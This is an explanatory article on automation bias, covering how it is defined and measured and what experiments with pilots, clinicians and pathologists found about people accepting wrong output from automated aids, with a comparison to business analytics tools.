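# Automation bias in business analytics and managerial tools, compared with aviation and medicine

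## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output of an automated aid, or its silence, instead of checking other available information. The aid may be a warning system in a cockpit, a program that alerts doctors to dangerous prescriptions, or software that proposes a price to a sales manager. Psychologists described the bias in the 1990s, working mostly with pilots, and medical researchers took up the idea as hospitals introduced computer alerts. Companies now use comparable software to forecast demand, score loan applications and rank job candidates, and a person often still has to approve the result. Software that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them is called a decision support system.

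Automation bias is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", according to a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Researchers still quote this definition, for instance in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so people rely on the aid's output instead of looking and thinking carefully themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

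Suppose a buyer at a supermarket chain uses software that proposes how much of each product to order. A typing error has turned last week's ice cream sales from 1,000 tubs into 10,000, so the software proposes an order ten times too large. The buyer could check the till records with one click, and approving the order without doing so is a commission error. The same software also flags shops with unusual stock losses, but it misses a shop where stock has been vanishing for a month. If the buyer leaves the weekly stock counts unread because no flag appeared, that is an omission error. In both cases the buyer had the means to find the problem. When someone follows a wrong recommendation and has nothing else to go on, the word "bias" doesn't really apply.

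### Over-reliance, complacency and aversion

Over-reliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms apply whatever the reason for the decision. A buyer who checks the till records, the weather and last year's figures, and still approves a bad order the software recommended, has over-relied on it without showing automation bias. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the older terms for these two failures, misuse and disuse, to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley.

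Neither is the same as trust, which is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust a system highly because it happens to agree with them. A survey of managers' confidence in a pricing tool is therefore weak evidence of whether they catch its mistakes.

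Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes it is working. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, lists three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than the situation calls for, and performance suffers as a result. Complacency concerns how a person monitors the system, whereas automation bias concerns what they do with its output. The two overlap in omission errors, which researchers classify differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. Mosier's wider definition, which counts errors from both incorrect and missing advice as automation bias, is more common in medicine and in studies of AI.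 A reader comparing error rates across papers therefore has to check which definition the researchers used.

Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs as well or better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military decisions, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain that it is not the exact opposite of automation bias. Someone strongly prone to automation bias towards a tool can't also be averse to it, but someone without the bias may simply be using the tool well. As an example of the harm aversion can do, they cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A company with dozens of tools can easily have both problems, and there is a large literature on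 managers' aversion to forecasts and price recommendations.

### Where the person decides in business analytics

Business analytics is the use of data and models to describe a business, predict outcomes or recommend actions. Textbooks usually call these descriptive, predictive and prescriptive analytics, and the three leave very different amounts of work to the person making the decision.

A sales dashboard presents figures, and the person using it decides which ones matter, what caused them and what to do next, so there is little to accept beyond the figures themselves. The danger is mostly that the user will overlook problems the dashboard doesn't show. For example, a manager who sees no red marker on a regional page may conclude that the region is fine.

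A predictive tool estimates something that nobody knows yet, such as next month's demand or the chance that a borrower will default, and a person uses the estimate to make a decision. The typical error is to accept the estimate without adjusting it for information the model lacks but the person has, such as the fact that a competitor has just opened across the road.

A prescriptive tool recommends a specific action, such as charging a certain price, ordering 600 units, or declining an applicant. The user either accepts the recommendation or overrides it, which means deciding to depart from it. Other software acts unless somebody stops it. The user then monitors the system, much as a pilot monitors an autopilot, and the concern is complacency.

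Predictions and recommendations overlap in practice. A credit score is formally a prediction, but a lender who declines everyone below a fixed score is using it as a recommendation.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

Measuring automation bias means comparing how often people err on the cases an aid gets wrong with how often people without the aid err on those same cases. This requires knowing the correct answer to each decision. A company can easily count how often its staff follow a recommendation tool, but that count alone is almost no evidence of automation bias, because it is sensible to follow a good tool most of the time.

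Suppose staff face 100 yes-or-no decisions and the aid gives the right answer in 80. Staff without the aid get 75 right: 62 of the 80 that the aid gets right and 13 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Staff with the aid accept 95% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice.

| Decisions | Right answers, no aid | Right answers, with aid | Errors, no aid | Errors, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right (80) | 62 | 76 | 18 | 4 |
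| Aid wrong (20) | 13 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| All (100) | 75 | 84 | 25 | 16 |

Staff using the aid get 84 of 100 cases right, compared with 75 for staff working without it and 80 for the aid alone. A manager would call the project a success. But the overall accuracy figure hides a rise in the staff's error rate, from 35% without the aid to 60% with it, on the 20 cases where the aid is wrong.

The aided staff accepted the aid's answer 88 times (76 plus 12). Other staff with the same 88% acceptance rate could get anywhere from 68 to 92 decisions right, depending on which 12 answers they rejected. They would get 92 right if all 12 rejected answers were wrong, and 68, fewer than people with no aid, if all 12 were right.

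The comparison with unaided people matters just as much, because some cases are hard even without a misleading aid. Staff who never saw the aid would still have given its wrong answer in 7 of the 20 cases. The aided staff gave 12 wrong answers, so the net effect of the aid is 5. Without the control group, an analyst would attribute all 12 to the software.

The aid prevents 14 errors and adds 5, so it lowers the total cost of errors unless the added errors cost on average more than 2.8 times as much as the prevented ones (14 divided by 5). Such a difference is plausible in a business, because models tend to fail on unusual cases, and an unusual case may be the largest customer or a market that has just changed direction.

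*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a medical experiment of this design. Correct computer support reduced participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. Participants whose system failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no alert system, so the absence of a warning was itself misleading. Acceptance and override rates could not have revealed this effect, because a system that raises no alert gives the user nothing to accept or override.

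### The measures

The simplest measure is acceptance of wrong advice, which is the share of cases with a wrong answer from the aid in which the person's final answer matched it. In the example, that is 12 of 20, or 60%, which needs to be compared with the control group's 35%.

A stricter measure counts correct answers that people changed to wrong ones after seeing advice. Researchers have people answer alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. Kahn and colleagues used this procedure with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People also follow bad advice from other people, so researchers need the comparison with a human analyst to tell whether automation has an effect. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used some version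 of this procedure.

Two ratios summarise the results. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, are among the researchers who use them:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

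A perfect user scores 100% on both measures. Suppose the staff in the example had answered alone first, with the same results as the unaided group, and had never abandoned an answer the aid agreed with. They start wrong on 18 of the 80 cases where the aid is right and switch on 14 of them, so their relative AI reliance is 78%. They start right on 13 of the 20 cases where the aid is wrong and keep their answer on 8, so their relative self-reliance is 62%. In the other 5 of those 13 cases, or 38%, they give up a correct answer to follow the aid.

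Another formula for over-reliance, listed by Raees and Papangelis, divides the number of correct answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of cases in which person and aid initially disagreed. In the example, that gives 5 out of 31, or 16%. The same behaviour by the same staff can therefore produce an over-reliance rate of 60%, 38% or 16%, depending on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis complain that the field has not settled on its metrics. This matters in practice because a percentage for over-reliance means very little unless the reader knows what the researchers divided by.

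Many business decisions are quantities, and there the usual measure is the weight that a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A planner expects to sell 1,000 units, the software forecasts 1,400, and the planner settles on 1,300. The weight the planner gave to the software's forecast is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if the planner ignores the software and 1 if the planner adopts its forecast.

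Like an acceptance rate, the weight alone doesn't show whether a planner trusts the software too much or too little, because the right weight depends on how accurate each of them is. If planner and software are equally accurate on average, neither tends to estimate too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5. If the planner's errors are instead typically twice as large as the software's, the best weight is 0.8 (the planner's squared error, 4, divided by the sum of the two squared errors, 5). A weight of 0.75 is therefore too much trust in the first case and slightly too little in the second.

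The answer-first procedure also has drawbacks. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice makes people think, which may reduce the bias the researcher wants to observe. At work, the recommendation is often on the screen from the start. The ratios also cover only advice that the aid gave, so measuring omission errors requires a control group or deliberately planted failures. All of these measures also require a right answer. A demand forecast can eventually be checked against actual demand, but a price has no such check because nobody sees what would have sold at a different price, and this adds to the difficulty of measurement inside a company.

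### Why people accept wrong output

One explanation for automation bias is that it saves effort. Checking takes time, and checking a tool that is usually right mostly confirms its answer. Raees and Papangelis describe people weighing the mental effort of a check against its likely benefit, so that they over-rely less when a mistake would hurt (an unprofessional email to a boss) than when it wouldn't (judging the mood of a tweet). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions marked as AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

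If effort largely explains automation bias, many laboratory results may overstate the problem for professionals. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the outcome and an incentive to hurry. All four that found no bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work, and where such studies did find the bias, it was much weaker. The West Point cadets were also less prone to it than a comparable group of 702 members of the public, though Kahn and colleagues can't prove that training was the cause. Business research calls for particular caution because, although Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with business or workplace tasks,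 such as approving loans or predicting incomes, 20 of their 22 studies used lay participants.

People also believe the machine is more capable than they are. This is often true on average, and the aid in the example does beat the unaided staff, 80 to 75. The mistake is to assume it is better in every case, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when an aid's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. In the experiment with 2,784 people, those with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer of its errors.

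Sharing responsibility is a third explanation. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they seem to do something similar when they work with a machine. Organisations can encourage this by treating AI systems as authoritative, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists as a cause of over-reliance because staff take it as a signal that nobody expects them to check. Managers also have a reason to follow an approved tool, because it gives them an excuse if they lose money, and they may have none if they override it. Following the tool is then a reasonable response to how the firm assigns blame, so "bias" may not be the right word, even though the firm still acts on the tool's mistakes.

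The last explanation is that people's attention is elsewhere, which can happen even if they don't trust the machine too much. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A pricing manager who has to approve 3,000 recommendations before noon while answering phone calls may know that the software makes mistakes and still miss them. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices.

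The four explanations can all be true at once, and most experiments can't separate them. They need different remedies, though. Telling people that the aid makes mistakes might correct an inflated opinion of it, but it doesn't give an overloaded manager more time.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviews research on general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks). It treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy because the bias discourages people from reasoning actively and verifying what they see. Bengio and colleagues state fairly definitely that users of older forms of automation, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, both overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect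 advice. For AI, they report evidence of the bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They say that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since the January 2025 edition. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views.

Bengio and colleagues give no general figure for the strength of automation bias. Its strength and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Several of the remedies they list, such as greater accountability, come from research on automation other than AI, and they warn that forcing people to work without the tool takes away part of its benefit. They report limited access to data on how people use AI systems in practice, and very little research that follows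 the same users over time. They name aviation, monitoring, medical diagnosis, writing and data labelling as settings for automation bias, but not pricing, forecasting, lending or hiring.

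## What did the experiments with pilots find?

Psychologists got an early look at people supervising very reliable computers by studying airline pilots. By the late 1980s, the pilot of a new jet spent much of each flight watching displays for problems that rarely appeared. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) called this "a classic vigilance task" and warned that people's limited ability to monitor had already contributed to accidents and near misses. In 1985, for instance, one engine of a China Airlines jumbo jet lost power. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they disconnected it, the aircraft rolled to the right, dropped steeply and was extensively damaged.

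### Shutting down the wrong engine

Kathleen Mosier's first experiment on the problem tested electronic checklists. Accident investigators had cited the misuse of paper checklists in several crashes, and electronic versions that kept track of skipped items seemed to be the solution. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, suspected that these would solve some problems and create others. They gave pilots a simulated engine fire in which the automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of pilots with the automated checklist followed the advice, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

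Six years later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed without warning and also gave a false alert of an engine fire. Every pilot who received the alert shut the engine down. Yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine on such an alert alone, but would reduce it to idle so that it remained available.

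Memory may be part of the explanation. When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots how they had reached their decisions, many "remembered" cues that would be expected in such an emergency but had not been present. A pilot who recalls a second sign of fire will sincerely report having checked, so interviews and questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether professionals verify a machine's output. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that the experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

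### A simplified cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a much simpler task to find out how many of these errors people would make without any aid. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button when any of four gauges entered its red zone, and pressed another whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

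The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. On six it gave no prompt, and on six it gave a wrong instruction. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always correct. The psychologist Linda Skitka gave the detailed results in her final report to NASA, *Automation*, and they can be set out like the worked example in the previous section:

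| Events | Correct responses, no aid | Correct responses, with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent (6) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All (100) | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(These are averages per student. The unaided figure for the "aid wrong" events follows from the others by subtraction.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to flag, compared with about 3% for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the unaided students outperformed the others. This is true of the planted failures, but the aided students scored five points higher on the task as a whole. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the experiment to the industry and presented the aided students' poor results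 on those failures as a warning about modern cockpit design.

The aid prevented about 11.2 errors per student and added about 6.2, so it did more good than harm unless an added error was more than about 1.8 times as serious as a prevented one. The aided students scored 88.7, almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone, so on balance they contributed next to nothing. If they had stayed as alert as the unaided group on the aid's 12 failures, they would have scored about 95.

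The aid announced 94 of the 100 events, but these students estimated on average that it announced 81%. They still relied on it too much, which does not fit well with the idea that people defer to computers because they overestimate them. Their beliefs about the aid did matter to some degree. Students who said that it made them more accurate, or that they could hand over responsibility to it, made more errors of both kinds (correlations from 0.44 to 0.66), though Skitka asked them only afterwards. The aid did not make the work feel easier or improve their steering.

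### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving?

Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and still believed the computer. To tell these cases apart, Skitka gave other students written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power station, with the conflicting information side by side. In the nuclear scenario, the computer warns that the reactor core is overheating while the gauges show nothing wrong, or the other way round. Students are told whether each source is 80% or 90% reliable, then decide whether to shut the reactor down.

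The bias disappeared. The average answer was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), and students tended to go with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people cut their search short but do not usually discount what they have seen.

The scenarios showed a different tendency, a preference for acting. When only one source indicated a shutdown, students tended to favor that source, whether it was the computer or the gauges, and did so more strongly when a real fault would have endangered the public. In the car scenario, the preference vanished if pulling over meant stopping in a dangerous area. Automated aids mostly prompt action, so some commission errors, such as shutting down an engine on a false fire alert, may result as much from this preference as from deference to the automation.

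However, the students were reading at a desk, not flying, and the scenarios gave them evidence that pilots would have to look for. The results show that people can weigh a computer fairly against other evidence once they have it in front of them. They only indirectly support the idea that pilots fail to look, by ruling out another explanation. There is also some evidence against Skitka's conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in earlier work by Skitka's group, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong recommendations even when the contrary data were easy to see. They propose the term weak automation bias for following a cue without consulting the evidence against it, and strong automation bias for following it in full knowledge of that evidence. Putting the evidence on the screen should help with the weak kind but may do little for the strong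 kind.

### A second person, training and accountability

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested this idea with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, in the same simplified cockpit. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped to monitor and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

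On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If two people watched independently and each missed 31%, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews on each side, an improvement that large should have been clear, but there was no significant difference. The co-pilots' arithmetic may have taken up the attention they were supposed to give to monitoring. Still, two people who rely on the same aid are not independent checks, although any firm that requires a second signature on its software's recommendations assumes they are.

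The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another learned that they had to. The third learned about automation bias, including people's tendency to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

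Only the training about the bias made a difference, and it reduced only commission errors. The group that received it obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for the group told it could check and 3.31 for the group told it must check. Omission errors did not change. Skitka and her co-workers published the experiment as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), with the same result. Summaries that credit the training with reducing omission errors are wrong.

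A likely reason is that a person who remembers the warning can check the gauges when a wrong instruction appears. When an alert is missing, nothing prompts a check, so the only defence is to watch the gauges all the time. Even the benefit for commission errors was modest, as the trained students still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions. They had also heard the warning only minutes earlier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would have lasted a month.

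The evidence on accountability is mixed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) paired studies of students with studies of commercial pilots to see whether having to answer for their decisions makes people check the automation. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. For the airline pilots in the 1998 study, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling more accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

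Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described themselves as accountable checked more, but only when they went back over the data. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to do both. One possible explanation for the difference between pilots and students is that professional pilots already expect to answer for what they do, so an experimenter's reminder adds little, whereas students earning course credit don't expect to until they are told.

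### Why steady reliability weakens monitoring

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review proposed that limited attention explains both complacency and automation bias. A busy operator with a reliable aid shifts attention from the raw instruments to work that only a person can do, which is often sensible. If the aid then misses a fault, the operator misses it too and makes an omission error. If the aid gives a wrong instruction, the operator doesn't look at the contrary evidence, or looks at it without taking it in, and makes a commission error.

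The process is self-reinforcing because each uneventful day makes checking seem unnecessary, so the operator checks less. This pattern is known as learned carelessness. Trust falls sharply when the operator first notices a failure, then recovers slowly.

In a central 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated flight while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. The routine detected a constant proportion of faults for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at catching the faults the automation missed. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught faults very well with either routine.

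Professionals show the effect too. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they had worked without it. Pilots with around 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than people who had never flown, but both groups became complacent, and practice did not eliminate the complacency.

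Improving an aid makes its remaining failures harder to catch, which is an uncomfortable trade-off for anyone who buys software. It also makes laboratory error rates harder to apply to real cockpits. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than real cockpit equipment does, so her figures overstate how often a pilot will face a wrong instruction and may understate the chance that the pilot will follow it.

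Divided attention can't fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the review by Lyell and Coiera, which found the bias in people who had only one task, particularly in medicine. They also argue, as the attention account does not, that errors should not count as automation bias when an operator has an unreasonable workload and no time to verify anything, because the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

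### Failures that over-trust does not explain

More recent aviation research has shifted some attention from whether pilots trust automation to whether they understand it. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, attributes the two fatal 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of MCAS, software meant to make the new aircraft handle like the earlier 737. The software wrongly pushed the nose down, and the pilots fought it rather than deferring to it. The crews did not understand what it was doing, and more scepticism towards automation would not have given them that understanding.

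A later simulator study supports this. Ten crews flew a full flight simulator without knowing that a fairly serious failure would force them to switch from monitoring to making decisions. *Investigating flight crew recovery capabilities* reports that crews did better when they knew the systems and procedures, had a sound attitude to automation and worked well together, and that performance deteriorated severely when those behaviours were absent. The sample is small and the findings are correlations, but they suggest why simply adding a second student to the simplified cockpit achieved nothing, since the second person needs to know what to look for and how to raise it.

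Mosier later argued, in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, that automated cockpits have changed the skill pilots need, moving their judgement from intuition towards analysis. A pilot landing by eye matches what they see to experience, while a pilot relying on computer displays has to work out whether the figures are consistent with one another. A pilot who accepts the most prominent figure skips that check.

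### What made these findings possible

Simulators are the most obvious advantage of studying pilots. Researchers could give a pilot wrong advice about a burning engine without endangering anyone, and give every other pilot the same advice at the same point in the flight.

The researchers also planted the failures themselves and knew the right response in advance. In Skitka's laboratory the gauges were always accurate and each event had one correct button, so it was clear whether a student had made an error. The pilots had standard training and procedures, so when one shut down a healthy engine, researchers could rule out that the pilot had never learned what to do and could treat the action as a departure from a shared standard.

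Outside the laboratory, pilots and controllers in the United States can report their own errors confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that the regulator does not handle the reports itself. The regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that people report promptly, which encourages reporting. The system defines complacency roughly as a lapse in watchfulness caused by assuming too readily that all is well, and analysts can use this definition to sort reports by cause.

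Researchers can't calculate error rates from such reports, because nobody files one for an uneventful flight, and a pilot who never noticed a missed alert has nothing to report. The reports were useful for deciding which failures to introduce in a simulator.

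## What have clinical studies found, and does it hold for AI?

Medical researchers seldom need a simulator to test how doctors respond when a computer is wrong. Hospitals keep heart tracings, X-rays and tissue slides, so researchers can show the same case to dozens of doctors, some with the computer's opinion and some without. In *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) searched for experiments on how people use automated advice and kept 74 of the 13,821 papers they found.

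Of the 74 studies, 31 were about healthcare and 43 were from other fields, including 27 from aviation. These totals come from adding up the entries in Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which contains a longer version of the review and lists the studies by year and field. The list has no separate category for business.

### How much harm wrong advice does

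The review's best-known figure is a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision when the computer is wrong (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). It comes from four experiments that compared people who received wrong computer output with people who worked without it. In three of them, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

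| Experiment | Wrong without the computer | Wrong with the computer | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs, 1995 | 40 of 57 (70%) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
| ECGs, 2003 | 78 of 180 (43%) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Drug orders, 2006 | 29 of 72 (40%) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
| ECGs, 2009 | 25 of 98 (26%) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
| All four | 172 of 407 (42%) | 231 of 427 (54%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

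The risk ratio is the error rate with the computer divided by the error rate without it. People made 42 wrong decisions per 100 without the computer, and about 12 more when it gave them wrong output. This comparison covers only cases in which the computer was wrong, so the same aid may still improve decisions overall, as in the 100-decision example.

Goddard describes the pooled analysis as small and indicative, which seems fair. Two of the four intervals include 1, so those two experiments alone can't rule out that the computer made no difference. The nurses' experiment also fits the analysis poorly, because a computer-generated order is a document to check, not advice about what to do.

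Wrong output affected treatment as well as diagnosis. In the 2009 experiment, 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong ECG reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw no reading. In a study of real patients cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Some of those doctors would presumably have misread the tracing anyway.

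Goddard also found four studies that counted negative consultations, the medical term for cases where people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing advice. These made up 6% to 11% of cases. In a 2005 study, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% when clinicians used the system, even though they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. They must therefore have changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 28% of cases, about four times as often.

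Goddard considers this rate the clearest measure of automation bias, because it leaves out people who were wrong from the start. But these studies did not control for other reasons someone might change an answer. The percentages also cover all cases, including those where the computer was right, and very few of the healthcare studies reported how accurate their computer was. A rate of 6% could mean that doctors usually rejected bad advice or that they rarely received any.

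### What made errors more or less likely

People who knew the task well were generally less likely to accept wrong advice from an aid, although novices gained the most from a good one. In one study, however, people monitored an aid less closely as they became familiar with it.

People seemed to rely on a system more when they trusted it and less when they were confident in their own judgment. In a 2005 study, doctors accepted a computer's advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure also tended to increase reliance, but there were exceptions. In one experiment, people inspected the data more closely when the task became harder, and their performance improved.

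The design of the aid also mattered. Clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. People used imperfect aids better when the system showed a confidence level for each piece of advice, or gave information about the situation rather than a recommendation. Most of these findings rest on one or two experiments, and the evidence on training and accountability is mixed, as it was for pilots.

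Results were least consistent for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. In four studies, inaccurate software led image readers to miss more disease and raise more false alarms. In four others, readers found more disease but also raised more false alarms, and a few studies found no automation bias. A 2001 study suggests one reason is that the software's false alarms mostly differed from those that human readers raise, so readers found them easy to dismiss. Wrong advice is presumably more dangerous when it resembles a mistake the reader might have made alone.

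Goddard concluded that automation bias was probably common but that few researchers had set out to measure it. Most had come across it while studying something else.

### Pathologists with an AI system

Goddard's search ended in January 2010, so it covers no current AI systems. Later studies often measured only whether doctors became more accurate with AI. According to *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, most studies that found such a benefit among pathologists did not examine whether the pathologists kept their independent judgement when the AI was wrong.

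Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of cancer tissue, which laboratories need to know because genetic tests can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The study used a working AI system's actual estimates, which were very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

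The experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues turned each estimate into a yes-or-no judgement about whether the image contained at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common sequencing method. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts switched their judgement to agree with the system. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases give an automation bias rate of 7%, which falls within Goddard's range.

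When experts changed their decision to follow the AI, they were wrong more often than right, even though the average error of their estimates fell. Average error falls whenever estimates move closer to the truth, but a decision with a cut-off depends only on which side of the cut-off the estimate is. Any firm that turns a score into a yes-or-no decision could see the same effect.

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. But when experts gave up a right answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI slightly more weight when rushed. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to settle whether time pressure matters, and Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' deadlines normally come from the number of samples waiting, not from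 a clock on each one.

The 7% figure may overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without AI. Tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, and some experts who first put an image just below 25% would have put it just above on a second look anyway. But 7% is also a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Among the correct estimates that the AI wrongly contradicted, the share that experts abandoned must be higher.

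### Radiologists with different levels of experience

An experiment with mammograms produced a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

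| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the advice was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which of its radiologists would catch an error. The most experienced group was better at resisting wrong advice, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases.

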